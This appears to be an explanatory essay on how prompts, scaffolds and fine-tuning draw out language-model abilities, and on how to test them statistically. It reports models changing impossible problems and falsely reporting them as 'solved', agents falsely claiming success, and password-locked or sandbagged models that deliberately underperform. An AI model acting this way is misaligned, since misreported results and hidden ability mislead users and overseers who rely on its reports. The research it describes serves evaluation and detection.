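|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's forecasts of its chance of solving each problem averaged 61.7%. If they had been accurate, it would have solved about 54 of the 87 problems, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. The forecasts were still useful for choosing between problems, since the model solved 4 of the 17 to which it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70.

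Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. It had given one problem a 90% chance because it could reduce the problem to some inequalities, which it then could not prove. OpenAI's prompt guards against the same mistake with a rule that reductions do not count as solutions.

Oddly, models can be this overconfident about open problems and also give up on them within minutes. The two studies used different models and problems, and Khaitan and colleagues let their model choose its own problems, which excluded the most famous ones. Even so, a lack of confidence does not seem to fully explain early stopping. A model may instead be copying how people usually write about open problems, or misjudging how much work fits into the time, as Kirgis and colleagues suspected of their agents.

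### When the claim is false

A claim that a problem can be solved may be false because no solution of the requested kind exists, or because the solution is beyond the model. From a random sample of problems, Jenne and colleagues collected 70 proposed counterexamples and 55 proposed proofs over three rounds with increasingly strong models. If most of those answers are right, a prompt that said "a proof exists" would have been false more often than true for the problems the models could resolve. Asking for a proof or a disproof, as Price did, avoids the first error.

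Pressure to produce an answer can also lead a model to solve an easier problem than the user intended. Some of the counterexamples that Jenne and colleagues collected, such as a graph with a single point, were so simple that whoever posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude them. Khaitan and colleagues discarded two of their model's answers because the researchers' wording had left out conditions that would have ruled those answers out. One answer set a quantity to zero, which made the central equation trivial.

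Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair could be solved, and the other included a detail that made the described situation impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but not pull down. The loads would raise the beam's left end by 3.49 millimetres, but in the impossible version a gauge shows that it dropped by 2.84 millimetres. The researchers did not warn the models that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve".

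Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, rejected most of the impossible problems but missed 12 out of 90. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but in 11 of them the model then changed the problem to one that made sense, solved that, and reported the original as "solved". For the beam, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, ignored the reading and gave the answer for a lifted end. An engineer who read the whole reply would see this correction, but in five of the 11 cases it appeared only in the explanation, so a program that read just the structured answer would miss it.

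The answer options had a large effect on the results. In a later test, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to name and explain the defect. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 under the original format in the same period. Some other models solved fewer of the valid problems after the change. Sonnet 5.5, for example, dropped from 29 to 25.

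These were short problems that the models answered without tools, and eight of the 12 misses involved the same kind of beam. The only suggestion that a solution existed was the request for one. But OpenAI's prompt removes the option of saying that the problem is unsolved, which is the opposite of adding a "flawed" option. If models sometimes report impossible problems as solved when they are free to object, forbidding the objection could plausibly make this more common. Nobody seems to have tested that directly.

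### Why mathematics can afford a false claim

In mathematics, a proof checker can greatly reduce the harm from falsely telling a model that a problem can be solved. In Lean, for example, a small core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. If the user wrongly tells the model that a theorem has a proof, the model may write hundreds of convincing arguments, but the kernel will reject them all. The user loses time and money but does not end up believing a false theorem. The agents in *ProofCouncil* cost about $213 per problem, which is tolerable for a failed attempt.

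A checker also lets a user demand a complete answer about a conjecture without saying whether it is true. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test built from conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, accepts a Lean proof or disproof of each conjecture, so the model can make progress even when the conjecture is false.

Working with a checker also seems to keep models' reports accurate. In *AutoformBench*, where agents could test their proofs as they worked, only 10 of 2,969 final reports disagreed with the grader. All ten falsely claimed success.

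The kernel checks only the Lean statement, which may not match the problem the user cares about. If the Lean version leaves out a condition, the model can prove that version without solving the real problem. Lean's main library also lacks many concepts used in research. For some of their nine solutions, Khaitan and colleagues had to assume geometric facts without proof because the library could not yet express them. Only 16% of the 12,151 open problems that Yao and colleagues collected came with a Lean statement.

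OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt relied on AI agents to check an argument written in English instead of requiring Lean, and the result was short enough for mathematicians to read. Longer informal proofs are riskier. OpenAI at first believed that its answer to another of the First Proof problems was correct, but changed its mind after experts discussed it. AI judges can also disagree. When the four judges in Li and colleagues' study read the same 82 answers from GPT-6 Astra, two judges each counted 9 as solved, and the other two counted 13 and 15.

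Outside mathematics, usually nothing like the kernel is available to check an answer. Yang and Wang could identify false answers because they had solved every problem themselves by two independent methods, which is impossible for a problem that nobody has solved. A claim about a new drug or material depends on facts that no program can derive from rules, so somebody has to run an experiment. If a user tells a model that a certain disease has a cure it can find, showing that its answer is wrong may take months of laboratory work.

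## How to test whether a prompt drew out a hidden ability

The only way to find out whether a claim about the author helps is to run the prompt with and without it, as with the solvability claim in the cycle double cover prompt. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model answers chemistry questions better after reading, "The author of the following answers is a chemist whose ability exceeds that of any human." A higher score with that sentence could mean that the model used more of the chemistry it knows, but it could also come from the mention of chemistry, fewer refusals, longer reasoning or luck.

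### Setting up the comparison

The test needs at least three versions of the prompt. The first contains only the question and measures default performance, and the second adds the claim of superhuman ability. The third instead adds a control sentence of the same length that makes no claim about ability, such as "The author of the following answers is a chemist whose office is on the second floor." If the claim beats the bare question but not the control, the gain comes from naming the subject or from adding text. Several control sentences are safer than one, because even irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour can lower accuracy, and the claim might look good only because a single control did harm.

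Comparisons with a known outcome help to check the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. A tester comparing prompts could likewise run the plain prompt twice and should find almost no difference. The paper also describes an earlier design with positive controls, which are changes known to have an effect. If a test can't detect a change known to help, its failure to detect a benefit from claiming superhuman or future authorship is only weak evidence that there is none.

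All versions of the prompt must run on the same model with the same settings and limits. In *Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026), Gemma 4 31B scored 50% on mathematics problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. With the same prompt and a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 85%, because it no longer ran out of space while looking for counterexamples. The higher score came from only 20 problems, but the difference is large. A claim of superhuman or future authorship may also make a model work for longer. That is a real benefit, but asking for more work might produce it too, so the tester should record the length of every answer.

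Testers should count refusals separately, since they explained much of the apparent gain in the Academy Awards experiment. For example, suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions under the plain prompt and gets 40 right, but answers 80 with the claim and gets 60 right. It gets 20 more right, but its accuracy on answered questions falls from 80% to 75%. The claim made it answer more often, but there is no sign that it became more skilful. Accuracy on answered questions can also mislead, because a model may decline the hardest ones. The best solution is to require exactly one answer to each question under every prompt.

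Test questions should concern facts or events from after the model's training cutoff. Otherwise, a claim of superhuman or future authorship may only help the model recall an answer it has already seen. For written work, the tester should measure correctness separately from judges' preferences, because a persona can make an essay more appealing without making it more accurate.

### How many questions the test needs

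A small gain can easily be luck. GPQA Diamond, a test used in research on expert personas, has 198 questions. If a model gets 60% of them right, the standard error, which measures how much the score typically varies by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 198) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the model's true accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%.

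Now suppose that the claim really does raise accuracy from 60% to 62%. Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of independent answers they need under each prompt is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.02² ≈ 9,300

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. GPQA Diamond would need 47 times as many questions. Detecting even a rise from 60% to 70% would take about 350 answers per prompt. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can do this calculation before a test begins.

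#### Repeated answers and paired comparisons

Asking the same 198 questions 47 times each is not equivalent, because answers to the same question are not independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, into two parts:

variance = (V_questions + V_answers / K) / n

Here *n* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of answers to each. V_questions measures how much the questions vary in difficulty, and V_answers measures how much the model's answers to a single question vary. Collecting more answers per question reduces only the V_answers term. In Miller's example, the questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, so V_questions is 1/12 and V_answers is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it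 by more than two-thirds.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent, because this can change the score and can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions, which repeats can't reduce. Answers may also still vary at temperature zero. Cázares ran one prompt twice at that setting and got scores of 73.9% and 79.7%.

Testing both prompts on the same questions, called a paired comparison, is more useful than giving them different questions because a hard question lowers both scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems and two models that solve about half of them. If each model gets different problems and answers each one once, the scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with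 averaging over many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Some uncertainty remains however often the questions are repeated, because a prompt may help on some questions and hurt on others. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the true effect of the claim varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points. Using Miller's value for V_answers, the smallest average effect that a paired test on GPQA Diamond could detect with 80% power is

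2.8 × √((0.1² + 2 × (1/6) / K) / 198)

The smallest detectable rise is about 12 points with one answer per question, 3 points with 25 answers and 2 points with an unlimited number. So even a test with unlimited answers could only just detect a rise from 60% to 62%.

A tester who counts repeated or related answers as independent will overstate how precise the result is. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if every answer were independent. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

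Repeated runs and pairing can't correct for questions that have leaked into the training data or that don't resemble the work the user cares about. Wang points out that if the user cares about only one conjecture, only the variation between answers matters. Repeated runs would therefore be enough to test the cycle double cover prompt, as long as the model's training data ended before the proof appeared, but the result would apply only to that conjecture.

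### Trying many prompts

People looking for a better prompt usually try several. If someone tests 40 useless prompts with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about two will seem to work. *evalci* offers a standard remedy, Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With 40 comparisons, the best result counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one that extreme less than 0.125% of the time. The correction has to include every prompt tried, not just those in the final report.

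The best prompt's score is also likely to be too high, because people tend to pick a prompt that got lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its average size when the questions are new:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the prompts' measured effects, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The last term, κ, is how many standard deviations the best result typically is above the average, about 2.16 for 40 prompts. If all 40 prompts are equally good, h² is zero. In that case, with one answer to each GPQA Diamond question and Miller's value for V_answers, σ is 2.9 points, so the best prompt will look about 6 points better than it is.

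The usual solution is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure it on another, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains. Statistical corrections may also work. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that one of them, SIREN, stayed within 0.21 percentage points of the reference score in tests of automatic prompt tuning.

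#### A ceiling for a single prompt

Cázares's experiment shows that a large gain can disappear on new problems. Over five weeks in spring 2026, he wrote more than 40 prompts for a mathematics competition. Each problem was to decide whether one equation implies another in every magma, a set with an operation that combines any two elements and need not obey any other rules.

With no added advice, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved 59.75% of 400 problems. It recognised 82.6% of the true implications but only 38.0% of the false ones. Its accuracy rose to 79.25% with the best prompt, which instructed it to check first for equations that only a one-element set can satisfy, and then to try a list of possible counterexamples.

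But the same prompt scored 55.5% on the competition's official benchmark, below the 56.3% scored with no advice. A simpler prompt that had scored 71.8% on Cázares's problems scored 65.3% on the official benchmark.

Picking the luckiest of 40 prompts on 400 problems would typically add about 5 points, so it can't explain most of the original 19.5-point gain. Cázares thinks the prompt suited his problems and not the official ones. But the official test also used a different provider and token limit, so the change of problems may not be the only cause of the drop. He reports that the official sample was 20 problems, but answering each of 20 problems once can't produce a score of 55.5%. If the sample was that small, the score's standard error was about 11 points. The drop of nearly 24 points would still be hard to explain by chance, but the official scores could not reliably rank the two prompts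 or show that the advice did harm.

Other competitors' prompts were also fragile. One scored 99.0% on one set of hard problems and 56.3% on another. A prompt that its author had labelled "hard3_overfitted" scored 81.3% on the set it was written for and 51.0% on the other.

Cázares describes a "single-prompt ceiling" of roughly 71% to 79% for this model on his main problem set. Advice that helped it recognise true implications tended to make it worse at rejecting false ones, and merging two prompts with opposite strengths produced a score roughly midway between theirs. The longest prompt he listed, at 4,878 bytes, scored lowest. He presents the ceiling as an observation, not a theoretical limit, and other people might write better prompts. The ceiling also depends on the model, since he reports that a stronger one reached 90.2% on hard problems without advice.

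### When no prompt works

A well-run test can show that a particular claim in a prompt does not help, but not that the model lacks the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model "possesses" an ability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability. For example, a prompt for translating French words can tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French dictionary. A tester would therefore have to rule out every reasonable prompt to prove that a model lacks an ability.

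Training can bring out abilities that prompting does not. To measure this, Greenblatt and colleagues hid known abilities in models by training each one to perform well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a chosen set of examples. For writing programs, solving mathematics problems and explaining errors in code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so the training must have revealed a skill that was already there. This is much less clear when training takes thousands of examples, as it did for predicting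 which AI research ideas would work.

Training on examples is less promising for superhuman abilities, because people may be unable to write good enough examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues used examples from a weaker model, the locked models became better than that model but often stayed far below their hidden level, regardless of the number of examples. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. It often worked, but did poorly in mathematics because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. Naturally hidden abilities may also be harder to recover than ones that researchers hid on purpose. In a small experiment, models that had the password lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later.

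#### Worked examples and fine-tuning

Putting worked examples in the prompt takes less compute than fine-tuning and does not require access to the model's weights. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared the two methods on models instructed to answer badly. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that saves compute by training a small number of added parameters. The table shows the models' accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%.

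| Model | Instructed to do badly | With five worked examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning did better on three of the four models, but worked examples did clearly better on Qwen3-32B. Worked examples also did better on two password-locked Mistral models, reaching 57.8% and 51.4%, compared with 39.2% and 21.5% for fine-tuning. These results seem to conflict with the 2024 results, possibly because these tests used multiple-choice questions, the type that needed the most training data in 2024. Neither method is always better, so testers should try both.

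Niyigaba and colleagues usually got better results by training only certain attention heads, small components that move information between parts of the text. They chose heads whose activity became less closely linked to that of related heads when the model answered badly. The method was also more consistent than ordinary fine-tuning, but it requires access to the model's internals.

#### Training without correct answers

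If nobody can supply correct answers, a model can train on labels it generates itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a method that starts with a few random labels, such as "true" and "false", and searches for a set in which the model can easily predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. Such a set is likely to reflect a concept the model already understands.

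The method reached 80% accuracy at judging which of two blog posts was written by a man, about the same as training on the true answers, while human annotators reached 60%. At checking solutions to school mathematics problems, it scored 77.0%, compared with 78.1% for training on the true answers. A carefully designed prompt was often no better than guessing on this and two similar tests. So a model can have much more ability than a prompt draws out, even when people have worked hard on the prompt. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the method's accuracy: favouring labels that are coherent under the pretrained model is like favouring simple explanations, which stops the model from fitting the quirks of a few examples.

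However, labels can be consistent with each other and still reflect the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods, including one that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When the task was to sort political statements by factual accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. No method was reliable on data like this, when the training examples were mostly of one type, or when some questions had no definite answer. All three conditions are likely in real tasks beyond human ability, where people could not easily spot the mistake.

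### Changing the scaffold

A scaffold can make a much bigger difference than the wording of a prompt. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, to 38.3%, by fixing the model's memory of each game. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

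The model used about a sixth as many output tokens with the new settings, so the gain did not come from writing more. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Companies that build scaffolds report even larger gains. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's scaffold, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. Part of that gap could come from the use of different games, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold but had an official score of 7.8%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes results by scaffold, which makes such comparisons easier to interpret.

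Letting a model keep its own reasoning is close to pure elicitation, because the ideas come from the model. A scaffold can also add abilities, for example by providing a program that searches through possible moves. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same distinction, and say their password-locked models can't be used to estimate what tools and scaffolds would add. A test of a prompt should therefore use the same good scaffold throughout.

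### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Saying that a model can do a task may mean that it succeeds at least once in many attempts or that it succeeds every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. They always succeeded at least once when given four chances at a group of similar questions, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

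Small error rates add up over several questions. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these models are probably more reliable on easy questions in general than this test suggests.

A prompt can make a model more reliable without extending the range of problems it can solve. The opening word "Okay" helped Olmo-3-7B get far more single attempts right, but the model solved hardly any more problems within sixteen attempts. A claim of superhuman authorship could conceivably extend the range without improving reliability, by leading the model to try unusual ideas that usually fail but occasionally solve a problem the plain prompt never does. To detect either effect, the tester has to record how many attempts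 succeed on each question, not only the average score or the best answer.

Which measure matters more depends on whether the user can check the answers. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent runs is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If a prompt works 1% of the time, a mathematician can still use it by generating many attempts and running a proof checker to find a correct one. The same prompt is useless to a patient who asks the model for a diagnosis, because they see only one answer and have no quick way to check it.
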